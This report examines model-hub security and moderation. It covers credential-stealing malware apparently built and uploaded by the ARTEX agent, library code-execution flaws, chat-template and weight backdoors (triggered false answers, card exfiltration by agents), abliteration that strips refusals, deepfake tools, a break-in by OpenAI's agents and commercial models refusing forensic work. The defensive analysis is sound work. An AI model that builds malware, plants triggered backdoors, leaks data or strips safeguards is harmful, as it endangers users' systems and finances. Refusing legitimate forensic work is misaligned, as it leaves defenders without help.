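Running unread code can expose credentials. On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, which contained a program for stealing them. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's investigation. The program collected the server's environment variables, where many organisations keep passwords and keys, and any access token for Kubernetes, which manages software across a group of servers.

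JFrog traced the model to ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive security work, running on GPT-5.4. The evidence came from the agent's mistake of testing the model on its own machine fourteen seconds after the upload, when the program published the agent's API key and database password on Hugging Face. JFrog has high confidence that the agent built and uploaded the model, but nobody has identified the person directing it.

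Five hours later the account published `mistral-7b-utterance`, which had no weights. That left no pickle file to scan, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The company disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

The custom code ran only if the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`. The first model also had two other ways to run code: a pair of malicious pickle files and a chat template that tried to escape from the software processing it. PyTorch's weights-only setting blocks the pickle files. Transformers blocks the template's escape by processing templates in a sandbox, but some model servers don't use a sandbox.

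The program sent stolen data to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository, so a firewall that allowed all traffic to Hugging Face would not have stopped it. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers download from the hub but blocking uploads. Servers that load models only from an internal registry don't need access to the hub.

### When code runs with the setting off

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off is sensible, but it has not always protected users. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a flaw that let a malicious model run code on the user's machine even with the setting off. Transformers can download kernels, small pieces of code that speed up a model's calculations. An internal field in the model's configuration could name any Hugging Face repository as the source of a kernel, and the library would download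 and run the Python code there without the user's approval.

The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines with the optional `kernels` package installed. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) instead lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. Upgrading to 5.3.0 or later fixes the flaw whichever range is correct.

Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the six months before the fix. That figure overstates the exposure, because `kernels` had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period and one machine can download a package many times. The company demonstrated the flaw but didn't report any real attacks that used it.

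Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, ten days after the report. The public vulnerability record did not appear until 24 May. Before then, the only public notice was an entry in the release notes that gave no severity and didn't mention that the flaw bypassed `trust_remote_code`. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions were still getting 7 to 8 million downloads a week.

A similar flaw affected LightGlue, a model for matching images. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-5241*, Transformers 5.2.0 read the trust setting from the model's own configuration and ignored the user's choice, so an attacker could turn trust on from inside the model. The table compares these flaws with the attacks in JFrog's report and the earlier gap involving local folders.

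| How the code could run | Did `trust_remote_code` have to be on? | What else was necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Custom code in the models JFrog found | Yes | Nothing |
| Pickle files in the first of those models | No | Loading without PyTorch's weights-only protection |
| Chat template in the first of those models | No | Software that processes templates without a sandbox |
| Kernel named in the configuration | No | Transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x and the `kernels` package |
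| LightGlue configuration | No | Transformers 5.2.0 |
| Text-generation code in a local folder | No | A Transformers version without the June 2026 fix |

Version 5.3.0 came out before the fix for local folders, so an organisation needs a newer version to fix both flaws. Pluto Security also recommends searching saved configuration files for `_attn_implementation_internal`, the field behind the kernel flaw. There is no good reason for this field to be set in a downloaded model's configuration.

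These flaws are a strong reason to load unfamiliar models in an isolated container without passwords or internet access, whatever the settings. PyTorch's weights-only protection had a similar flaw in 2025, so the problem isn't limited to one library.

### How a chat template can add instructions

A chat template marks the parts of a conversation and can also include system instructions, which are rules set by whoever runs the service. Most templates are small programs written in Jinja2, a language that supports loops and conditional statements. The software runs the template each time it sends a conversation to the model.

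An attacker can add a few lines to a model's chat template that insert an extra system instruction whenever the user's message contains a certain phrase. The user sees only the original message and the reply. The weights don't change, and a sandbox doesn't help because the template only produces text, as it is meant to.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested this on 18 models from seven families. In one test, the altered template instructed the model to give plausible but wrong answers whenever the user asked for precision. The researchers asked 500 factual questions with and without the trigger phrase, using both the original and the altered template. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the altered template and the trigger phrase were used together, but changed very little with either one alone.

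The wrong answers were easy to believe. One model gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, in the same confident style as its correct answers. The effect varied a lot between models. Llama-3.1-70B got almost every triggered question wrong, while Qwen3-4B still answered 68% of them correctly.

The risk is greater for agents because they can act as well as write. In a simulated online shop, a browser agent with an altered chat template sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials, then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three trials that never reached the checkout.

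On AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks, the hidden instruction succeeded in 61% of triggered runs with Mistral-8B and 69% with GPT-OSS-20B. The rate was 19% with Qwen3-8B, partly because that model often ran out of space for its reasoning. A defence that marks text from outside sources as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the malicious instruction came from the template. Logging all text that reaches the model, instead of only the user's messages, would at least leave a record of any added instruction.

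Hugging Face's scans raised no warning about the altered models that Fogel and colleagues uploaded. When they reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it wasn't a vulnerability in its system. The developer of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, said that users were responsible for reviewing what they download.

### Altered templates in real attacks

Attackers have since used this method outside the laboratory. Düzgün scanned 3,273,389 repositories and found five malicious models, all with altered templates. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, so the scan flagged about one in 45,000 of those. The true number of malicious models could be higher, because a scan finds only the patterns its author knows to look for.

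Two of the five were the Mir2k models, whose attack depended on the user copying a command from the reply. The other three came from the account `timdedid` and targeted coding agents. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026) reports that when a user typed the phrase "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. An agent with command-line access could do this without the user copying anything.

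Hugging Face later disabled the models, according to Faisal, but one copy was still available on Ollama when he wrote on 28 November.

Choosing another format doesn't remove this danger. Düzgün points out that safetensors and PyTorch models have the same kind of template, usually in `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`.

### Comparing a template with the original

The main check is to extract the model's template and compare it line by line with the one in the original publisher's repository. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this for GGUF files. The malicious addition in their tests was under ten lines. A person could easily miss it in a template of several hundred lines, but it shows up clearly in a comparison.

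All five models in Düzgün's scan were advertised as uncensored versions, so no official release of the same model existed. In such cases, a reviewer can compare the template with the base model's. The reviewer also has to check the revision the organisation will use. Mir2k changed its templates only after uploading the models, so a comparison made before the change would have missed the added command.

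A difference between templates doesn't prove an attack, because publishers and companies also change them to fix mistakes, add safety rules or support new tools. Fogel and colleagues therefore consider a simple comparison impractical at large scale. It seems quite practical for an organisation that reviews a few dozen models a year, because somebody can read each difference. The table lists suggested responses to common results.

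| Result of the comparison | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|
| The templates are identical | Record the template's digest and continue |
| Only spacing or comments differ | Use the original template |
| A fixed system instruction is new | Ask who added it and why |
| The template looks for certain words in the user's message and then adds instructions | Reject the model unless the publisher can explain it |
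| No original template exists | Read the whole template, or choose another model |

Reviewers can also reuse earlier work. In April 2026, Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates. Once a reviewer has read and approved a template, the organisation can recognise exact copies by their digest.

Users can also replace the bundled template with the publisher's original. The server program in llama.cpp, a popular way to run GGUF models, can load a template from a separate file. The replacement must match the format used in the model's training, or the model's answers may get worse.

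Fogel and colleagues suggest that hubs should also scan templates for suspicious combinations, such as a check for particular words followed by a new system instruction. This scan would have caught the altered models in their study, but it would probably miss the same logic if an attacker disguised it, so comparing a template with a trusted original is the stronger test.

### Backdoors in the weights

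An attacker can get a similar result by training the behaviour into the model, which then responds to a trigger, such as a phrase or topic, and otherwise behaves normally. The attacker could add poisoned examples to the training data, train an existing model further or edit its weights directly. Fogel and colleagues describe an earlier method called Virtual Prompt Injection, which trains a model to respond to a trigger as if the attacker had added text to the user's prompt. The effect is much like that of an altered template, but there is no added text for a reviewer to find.

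Anyone who publishes a further-trained version of an open model has the access needed to add a backdoor through training. This takes more effort than editing a chat template, which may be why an attacker would choose the template first.

A file scanner can't detect a trained-in backdoor because harmless and backdoored models both consist of billions of numbers in the same arrangement, and no particular number contains the trigger. The safetensors format prevents a weights file from containing a program, but it can't restrict what the model has learned.

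If a repository claims to hold an unmodified copy of a model, a reviewer can compare the digests of its weights with the original publisher's. If they match, nobody has added a backdoor to the weights. This check can't rule out a backdoor in the original or in a derivative, whose weights differ anyway.

Further training may not remove a backdoor either. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper that Fogel and colleagues cite, found hidden behaviour that persisted through safety training. An organisation that adapts a downloaded model to its own work should assume that any backdoor could remain.

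### What behaviour tests can find

The remaining check is to run the model and watch what it does. This can work only if the tests happen to include the trigger. If a share f of ordinary prompts contains it, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen test prompts does is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The table gives the result for three triggers and two sizes of test.

| How often the trigger appears | Chance with 500 prompts | Chance with 10,000 prompts |
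|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 prompts | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 prompts | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a million prompts | 0.05% | 1% |

A common backdoor trigger such as "What is" would appear in almost any set of test questions, but a long random password would practically never appear by chance, so a model with that trigger could pass every test. A general benchmark score does not help detect such a backdoor, because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

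Even when a test includes the trigger, the reviewer may not notice the change, for example if a fluent answer contains one wrong fact. Asking questions with known answers and giving the same prompts to the base model both help. If a derivative's answers suddenly get worse on one topic or after one phrase, the reviewer should investigate, although ordinary training can also cause differences.

The best test prompts come from the work the model will do, because an attacker who wants to affect real users needs a trigger those users are likely to type. For an agent, the tests should include realistic tasks in an isolated system with fake passwords and tools that record every call. An attempt to send a fake password to an unknown address is much easier to recognise than a subtly wrong sentence.

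Researchers are also working on automatic detection. Fogel and colleagues cite the example of UniGuardian (2025), a defence intended to detect backdoor attacks, prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in a model's input) and other adversarial attacks. A detection rate means little without the test conditions, because a tool that finds most short trigger phrases in small models may do much worse when the trigger is a topic or the model is ten times larger. Before relying on a detector, a reviewer should ask which models and triggers its developers tested, how often it flagged harmless models, and whether it needs the original model for comparison.

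A backdoor with a rare trigger can escape all of these checks, so the decision to accept a model also depends on what the model will be able to do. A backdoor in a model that only summarises documents could spoil a summary, while the same backdoor in an agent with passwords and a command line could give an attacker control of a server. An organisation might reasonably accept a little-known publisher's model for summarising documents but refuse to use it as an agent with that access.

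## Moderation of harmful, deceptive and illegal uploads

Malware scans and backdoor tests protect the person who downloads a model, while moderation mostly protects other people from models that work as described but still cause harm. For example, an add-on for making fake nude pictures of a politician may be an accurately named safetensors file containing nothing a scanner would flag, so somebody has to judge what it is for.

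Models are harder to moderate than photographs. Gorwa and Veale (2023) point out in *Moderating model marketplaces* that an AI system can both contain content and serve as an open-ended tool. A model has no fixed output to inspect, so a moderator has to run it or judge it by its name, model card and example images.

Moderation also affects organisations that only download models. Their staff can fetch anything the hub leaves up, and a mistaken removal can take away a model they rely on.

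### From written rule to appeal

Hugging Face's content policy lists what it restricts, and the company reserves the right to act on new risks that the list doesn't mention, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, part of an archive of companies' terms. This lets the company react quickly, but uploaders can't know every rule in advance.

Moderators then have to find violations. Searching names and tags takes little effort but works only if publishers are open about what they upload. Otherwise, hubs depend heavily on user reports. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a user who reports a repository picks a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and describes the problem, which opens a public discussion. A public discussion is awkward for someone who has found a tool for making fake nudes of them and doesn't want to alert its maker. Hugging Face has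 also received at least one private report, which staff member no-mad mentions in *Illegal or restricted content*, a notice to an uploader.

If moderators decide that an upload breaks the rules, they can choose between several responses:

- Label it, for example as "Not For All Audiences", so that users know what to expect.
- Lower its ranking, which makes it harder to find.
- Gate it, so that users must accept conditions or get approval first.
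- Disable or delete it.
- Suspend the account.

The uploader should then get a notice with reasons. In the example from no-mad, the problem was the gallery of a Space, a web demo that runs on Hugging Face. Under the notice, the owner had to remove the offending material or add safeguards, after which the page would be reinstated. The owner could still edit the Space in the meantime. This seems proportionate for a problem that could be fixed.

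An uploader who disagrees with a moderation decision can complain to Hugging Face and then go to an independent dispute body. The company promises to respond to complaints but sets no deadline, as ConductAtlas notes. A business whose model is removed by mistake can't tell how long it will wait for a response.

### What three hubs prohibit

Civitai is a site for sharing image-generation models. GitHub mainly hosts software, including many programs that use models from elsewhere, but it also hosts the models behind PyTorch Hub. The table compares the rules of Civitai, GitHub and Hugging Face on depicting real people.

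| Hub | Sexual content of real people | Other models of real people | What a moderator has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Banned without explicit consent | No explicit ban | Whether the content is sexual and whether the person agreed |
| Civitai | Banned | Banned since May 2025 | Whether the model depicts a real person |
| GitHub | Bans projects that are designed for it or encourage it, without consent | Not among the banned uses of AI tools | The whole project, including its settings and marketing |

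Civitai's rule is the easiest to apply because moderators don't have to guess what users will do with a model, but it also bans harmless uses, such as mocking a head of state. GitHub's rule covers any project that even suggests making such images, so it is harder to evade by careful wording but leaves more to the moderator's judgement.

Hugging Face's rule is harder to interpret. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* quotes it as prohibiting sexual content "created without explicit consent", but a model that reproduces an actress's face isn't itself sexual content, even if users can prompt it for nude images. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) quote a broader rule in *Deepfakes on Demand*, against any content published without the consent of the people represented, and conclude that all the models of real people they found probably broke it.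 But 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (July 2025) found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade such models. The company may have narrowed the rule in between, since the version that ConductAtlas archived is dated April 2025. An assessor should save a dated copy of any policy before relying on it.

### Abliterated models and the hacking rule

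Abliteration suppresses the part of a model's internal activity that leads to refusals, so that the model seldom refuses requests. A tool called Heretic, which appeared in late 2025, has made this much easier. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that publishers released about 89 original uncensored models a month on Hugging Face before Heretic appeared and about 338 a month afterwards.

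Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic" in July 2026, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an investigation for the news site Transformer. These were only about 0.2% of the models on the site, but the security company ThreatDown counted 22 million downloads of more than 6,000 such models in 30 days. That figure probably includes many repeat downloads.

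Hugging Face's policy prohibits content designed to gain unauthorised access to systems and content that attempts to generate malicious code, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. It doesn't ban abliterated models as such, so it may allow a general-purpose one to stay up, but it doesn't seem to allow one advertised for breaking into systems.

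In early October, Hugging Face took down an abliterated version of the language model GLM-5.3 that its publisher had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. In November, Stokel-Walker found at least three other offerings with similar marketing still on the site. The makers of one claimed that in tests it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers, which record what someone types. The publisher of the deleted model still offered another abliterated version of GLM-5.3 to users who accepted some conditions.

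Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model but not the others. Moderators may have acted on a complaint about that model without searching for similar ones. A publisher couldn't tell from these decisions what the rule means in practice.

### Should hubs host abliterated models?

The argument for removal is that hosting makes a harmful capability easy to obtain. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the result to everyone is different. Stokel-Walker also cites tests in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

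10a Labs examined 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model, and classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, for example because they were made for fraud or writing malware. The rest could have both good and bad uses. The 25% is a rough estimate, because an AI model did the classifying and nobody measured its accuracy. It is also a share of projects, many of which may have hardly any users.

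Supporters of hosting argue that safeguards also block legitimate work. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, the commercial models it tried first refused to help with the forensic analysis, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers. The refusals are good evidence of over-refusal but weaker evidence of a need for abliterated models, because an ordinary open model with fewer restrictions might be enough. Researchers also use models without refusals to study how safeguards work and how easily they fail. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research laid the groundwork for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

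Another argument against removal is that it may achieve little, because deleting an original model leaves compressed copies in other accounts and on other sites, such as Ollama. 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies.

But three accounts produced 52% of the copies, so a hub could have more effect by acting on those accounts than by pursuing more than 1,000 original publishers. Suspending a large account can harm many users, though. One of the three had published more than 26,000 models, of which 364 were uncensored copies and most of the others were presumably ordinary conversions that people use.

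Ease of installation also seems to matter more than the number of models available. New applications began to increase in mid-2025, when Ollama was making these models easy to install and before Heretic greatly increased their number. If convenience does matter more, removing models could reduce misuse even though copies survive elsewhere.

On this evidence, hubs have a good case for removing models marketed for crime, because researchers can usually study a similar model without that marketing. The case for removing every abliterated model is much weaker. Requiring approval for the most capable ones could be a reasonable compromise, but only if someone checks the applications, since anyone can tick a box to accept conditions.

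An organisation can ban abliterated models internally, except for named research projects, without settling this debate for everyone. It has a further reason to be careful, because attackers advertised all five malicious models in Düzgün's scan as uncensored.

### Sexual deepfakes of real people

Tools that make sexual images of a particular person without consent are much harder to defend on the grounds that a model has many uses. Most of these tools are adapters that let an image model reproduce one person's face. Hawkins and colleagues found that some makers needed only about 20 pictures of the person, so people who aren't famous can also be targets.

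By the end of 2024, Civitai had 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which had been downloaded almost 15 million times. The researchers also labelled 15,349 image models from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand. Of these, 1,884 of the 10,191 from Civitai (18%) and 197 of the 5,158 from Hugging Face (4%) depicted real people. The Civitai sample contained only adapters, which may explain part of the gap. About 96% of the models of real people depicted women.

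At that time, Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but not models that could make them, so publishers could comply by choosing modest example images. Civitai tightened these rules under pressure from payment companies. It first stopped people from earning money from real-person content and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May 2025 it banned models of real people, as 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports.

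Civitai said it had to comply to keep offering creators ways to earn money. It said it was working on ways to verify consent, which could allow some of these models to return. In a later post, Civitai said Stripe had agreed to process card payments for part of its service because of Civitai's moderation system. Payment firms therefore seem to have strongly influenced Civitai's rules, though it also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

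The ban moved some of the problem to Hugging Face. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, but users had organised to save copies. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of these models on Hugging Face, under names such as "LORA" or "Test model". A separate website listed which file depicted whom. Moderators who searched Hugging Face for celebrities' names, or relied on tags, would have missed these files.

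Other uploaders were open about their purpose. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one account with more than a dozen tools explicitly intended for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and a senior American judge. Hugging Face had removed some similar tools after investigations in 2025, but most of the accounts identified in those investigations still existed.

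Spaces make such tools available to people with no technical skill. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the watchdog AI Forensics, examined the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% checked their output for explicit content, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures. Seven of nine models behind leading image-editing Spaces removed a woman's clothes from an AI-generated test picture when asked.

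The researchers also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but returned only an error message. They collected 1,081 different requests in a week, and 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were for undressing or sexualising a person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. An AI model classified the requests, and the researchers checked only some of its decisions. The shares may also differ on other Spaces. Nobody had advertised these Spaces for sexual images, so marketing is unlikely to explain the demand.

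Two days after the report came out, Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face to explain its safeguards, in a letter that the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) posted. The letter cites press reports that the company acknowledged a "gap" in its developers' use of safeguards but said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform was technically impossible. That is true of models people download and run themselves, but less convincing for Spaces, because they run on the company's own service and a few already check their output. Hugging Face could at least require an output checker in the most popular image-editing Spaces.

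### Spam without a useful model

Some uploaders use a hub only to attract visitors. In *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (2 December 2026), Fadilpašić reported a campaign that offered players cheats and led them to a program that steals information. A page on a well-known site may look more trustworthy and rank higher in search results than one on an unknown site.

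Hugging Face's policy bans scams, and nobody has a research reason to keep scam pages, so moderators don't face a hard question about their purpose. The difficulty is the number of pages. A file scanner has nothing to detect in a page that contains only text and a link, and deleting pages one by one would probably be too slow. A hub could instead limit how many repositories a new account can create and look for groups of accounts that post nearly identical text.

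For an organisation, the simplest protection is to let staff download only from approved repositories, which excludes almost all spam.

### What the law requires of a hub

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how online services handle illegal content. A hosting service must let people report such content and, if it removes or restricts an upload, give the uploader what the European Commission calls a "statement of reasons". Online platforms must also give users at least six months to challenge a decision, as Crowell & Moring's *Notice and Action Mechanisms in the DSA* explains. Hugging Face's policy refers to the Act's independent dispute bodies, so the company seems to accept that these duties apply to it.

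The duties increase with a service's size. White & Case (2026) explains that very large platforms must also assess and reduce wider risks, including risks to children. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Hugging Face had 18 million users worldwide in September. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the Act's definition also includes people who visit without an account.

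The DSA leaves it to other laws to define what is illegal, so it applies to a model file only if another law makes that file illegal. A change to the EU's AI Act could do this for some deepfake tools. In June 2026, the European Parliament voted to ban AI systems designed to make non-consensual intimate images, as well as systems without reasonable safeguards against making them. The ban was due to start on 2 December, but the Council of the EU had not yet adopted it when Bouchaud and Semenzin wrote.

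In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires covered platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images and videos, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not cover the models that make them.

| Law | What it requires | Does it reach models? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | A way to report illegal content, reasons for removals and a route of appeal | Only if another law makes the model illegal |
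| EU ban on "nudifier" systems | No such systems on the EU market | Probably yes for a working Space; less clear for an adapter on its own |
| US Take It Down Act | Prompt removal of non-consensual intimate images after a valid request | No |
| UK law on nudification tools | A ban on distributing the tools, not yet in force in June 2026 | Yes, once in force |

A victim could therefore use the American law to have a fake picture removed from a model's page, but the adapter that made it could stay online. The hub could still delete the adapter under its own policy, so its written rules matter most where the law covers only images.

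Brandstätter (2026), in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*, reports that the European Commission was examining the AI Forensics findings on Hugging Face and had pointed to both the DSA and the AI Act. The examination may not lead to a formal case.

### How to judge a hub's moderation

An assessor can test a hub's moderation with five measures. The last column applies them to Hugging Face.

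| Measure | Test | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Two people apply the rules to the same borderline models and compare answers | Clear on sexual content without consent; unclear on models of real people |
| Response time | Days from report to action | Same day for one malware account; over a week for models in a news report |
| Consistency | Search for models like one the hub removed | One hacking model removed, at least three similar offerings left up |
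| Re-uploads | Search for the digests of banned files | Over 5,000 models that Civitai had banned |
| Published figures | Reports, removals and successful appeals, by type of content | Check the EU's database and ask for annual totals |

Hugging Face was slower to act on deepfake models. *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, published by Transformer, found the re-uploaded Civitai models still online more than a week after 404 Media had reported on them. Some difference in speed is understandable, because it is easier to judge whether a file contains malware than what a model is meant for. But another site had already identified and banned these files.

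Reports on Hugging Face open public discussions, so an assessor can measure response times without the company's records. The assessor could pick 50 reports from one month and note when, if ever, the hub acted on each. This may make the hub look slower than it is, because deleting a repository may also delete its discussion, which would leave unresolved cases overrepresented.

Unchanged re-uploads are also easy to detect. Civitai identifies each model by its SHA-256 digest, and the people who archived its banned models used those digests to help users find copies. A hub could use the same digests to block copies at upload. This would take little effort, but it would stop only exact copies.

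In January 2025, the child-safety organisation Thorn published figures from Civitai, which had removed 183 models optimised for generating child sexual abuse material and banned 17,436 accounts for policy violations. These figures show that Civitai acts on its rules, but not how much it misses. A higher number of removals could mean either better enforcement or more abuse.

Figures on appeals help show whether a hub removes too much. Facebook, for example, restores about 30% of removed content when the user objects, according to Crowell & Moring. The European Commission's DSA Transparency Database lets anyone search platforms' individual moderation decisions. If a hub required to submit its decisions has few or no entries there, the assessor should ask why.

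## Reporting, removing and recalling dangerous models

A complaint about a deepfake tool goes to the hub's moderators. Someone who finds a security problem must first work out who can fix it, because the fault may be in the hub's own servers, the software that loads models, or a single model.

### Who should get the report

| Where the fault is | Example | Who should get the report | Who fixes it | Usual public record |
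|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hub's own systems | The flaws behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face | The operator's security team | The operator | An incident report, if the operator publishes one |
| A loading library | The kernel flaw in Transformers | The library's maintainers | The maintainers, then every user who upgrades | A CVE number and an advisory |
| One model | A model that opens a remote connection to an attacker | The hub, and whoever hosts the attacker's server | The hub removes it; users delete their copies | Often only a warning label or a researcher's post |

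A CVE number is a public identifier for a flaw in a particular product. Security tools use these numbers to find machines that run an affected version. CVE numbers suit a library such as Transformers because a fix protects only the people who install it.

If the flaw is in the hub's servers, the operator can fix it once for all users. Users have nothing to install, so there is often no CVE, and they may never hear about the flaw unless the operator discloses it.

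A malicious model doesn't usually get a CVE, because it works as its maker intended and there is nothing to patch. For ordinary software, OpenSSF keeps a public database of malicious packages that tools can check automatically, but models have no equally established list. Ali and Case published their own advisories, alongside ModelShield's code, for the real-world malware they found on Hugging Face, but an organisation would see these only if it knew where to look.

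Deleting a malicious model from a hub doesn't protect people who already have it, so reporting it to the hub alone may not be enough. The fake Qwen2 model that Ali and Case found opened a reverse shell, a connection from the user's computer to the attacker's server. They reported it to Hugging Face and to Amazon Web Services, which hosted the server and acted on the report. Shutting down such a server can protect people who have already downloaded the model.

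### How the Keras report fell between two teams

Even when people agree where a flaw is, they may disagree about whether it needs fixing. When Digregorio and colleagues reported the HDF5 flaw they found in Keras, Google's security team first marked the report "Won't Fix" and declined to treat safe mode as a security boundary, meaning a barrier it would defend against attackers. The Keras developers later fixed the flaw.

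Google's first answer would make sense for a guard against accidents, but the name "safe mode" suggests more protection than that, and many developers in the researchers' survey trusted it. If the researchers had accepted that answer, those developers might have kept trusting a setting that did nothing for HDF5 files.

Digregorio and colleagues found very few existing CVEs for the protections they tested in Keras and Skops. They then found six new flaws, and their work led to the first officially recognised CVEs against Keras's safe mode. A short list of CVEs may therefore just mean that few people have looked for flaws.

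Reports of altered chat templates got a similar response from Hugging Face and LM Studio's developer. Together, their answers left users to find the altered templates themselves.

A researcher can reduce this risk by privately reporting the vulnerability to both the company's security team and the project's maintainers, and asking which will request a CVE. An organisation that relies on a protective setting should check whether the maintainers treat it as a security boundary. If they don't, any later bypass may not get a fix or an advisory.

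### How long a dangerous model remains a threat

A dangerous model's exposure time runs from its upload until somebody deletes the last local copy. It has three parts:

exposure time = detection time + removal time + clean-up time

Detection ends when somebody recognises the danger and reports it, and removal ends when the hub stops people downloading the model. Clean-up then lasts until no user has a copy. The table applies these three stages to the reverse-shell model.

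| Part | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The attacker uploaded the model on 27 March 2026, and none of the hub's scanners flagged it before ModelShield did | 3 days |
| Removal | Hugging Face removed the model after the researchers' report | Up to 2 days |
| Clean-up | Users had to find and delete their own copies | Unknown |

If Ali and Case reported the model as soon as they found it, it was on the hub for five days at most. It had 108 downloads when they found it, or about 36 a day. At that rate, another two days would have added 72 downloads. Automated scanners or other researchers probably made some of these downloads, so the number of people at risk may be much lower.

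Suppose one user's copy stayed in a shared cache for 90 days after the hub removed the model. The user could be exposed to that copy for up to 95 days, and even instant removal would have shortened this by only two days. The hub's speed mainly affects how many people download the model, while how long each person remains at risk depends much more on their own organisation.

Fast detection doesn't always keep downloads low. Ali and Case continued scanning until 19 August and found a malicious model disguised as MiniLM, a small language model, within an hour of its upload, when it already had 126 downloads. A hub could prevent such early downloads by holding back new files until its scans finish, but only if its scanners can recognise the malware.

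Removal may also take months or never happen. Of the 41 malicious models in Ali and Case's main scan, 29 were still on Hugging Face in September 2026. These included all seven that the hub's own scanner had flagged, one only in part. Nine of the 12 missing models came from one account, whose owner may have deleted them.

Most of the remaining models have names that describe them as tests or demonstrations, so the company may tolerate them as research. That doesn't explain why the scan's other example of real-world malware, the model that sends out information about the user's machine, is still online. The hub's scanner had flagged it, and Ali and Case write that they reported all the real-world malware they found. It had no recorded downloads when they found it, which may have made it seem less urgent, but there is little reason to leave it online.

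Waiting a few weeks before adopting a model helps an organisation avoid new malware only if somebody is looking for malware and the hub acts on what they find. ModelShield found half of the 41 malicious models within five days of their first commit and the last after 23 days, but users could still download most of them in September.

### Why deletion doesn't recall a model

Deleting a model from a hub stops people downloading it from that page, but does not remove the copies in users' caches, shared drives, backups and container images (the packages from which servers start software). A program pinned to the malicious revision can keep loading it from the cache without contacting the hub, so its users may not notice that the model has been deleted.

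Copies may also remain on other sites, as the altered-template model did on Ollama. Deleting an original doesn't delete its derivatives either, and whether these are dangerous depends on the attack. If someone loads a malicious pickle file, trains the model further and saves the result in safetensors, the new file probably won't contain the malicious code, but the code will already have run on that person's machine. A hidden instruction in a chat template can easily pass into every compressed copy, and a backdoor in the weights may survive further training.

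None of the main hubs appears to promise that, when it removes a model, it will notify people who have already downloaded it. Notifying them would often be difficult, because people can download most public models without logging in. The operator may have only an IP address, which could belong to a whole company or a cloud service. Notifying users of gated models is easier, since the operator knows which accounts it gave access to.

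A public list of removed models would avoid this problem. If it gave each model's repository name, revision and file digests, organisations could automatically compare it with their own records, and the hub wouldn't need to know who had downloaded what. Some users would welcome such alerts; one commenter on Hugging Face's July disclosure asked whether there was a feed for future security incidents.

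Until hubs offer this, each organisation has to recall models itself:

1. Block the model's name and file digests in the internal registry and any download proxy.
2. Use logs to find machines that loaded the model, disconnect them, and replace every password and key they could reach.
3. Search caches, shared drives, container images and backups for the same digests.
4. Search bills of materials and base-model records for derivatives, whose digests will be different.
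5. Delete the copies, except for one in an isolated store as evidence.

The second step is urgent because deleting a file doesn't undo what it has already done. If the reverse-shell model ran even once, the attacker may have installed something else or copied passwords. Rebuilding the machine is usually safer than trying to clean it.

### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

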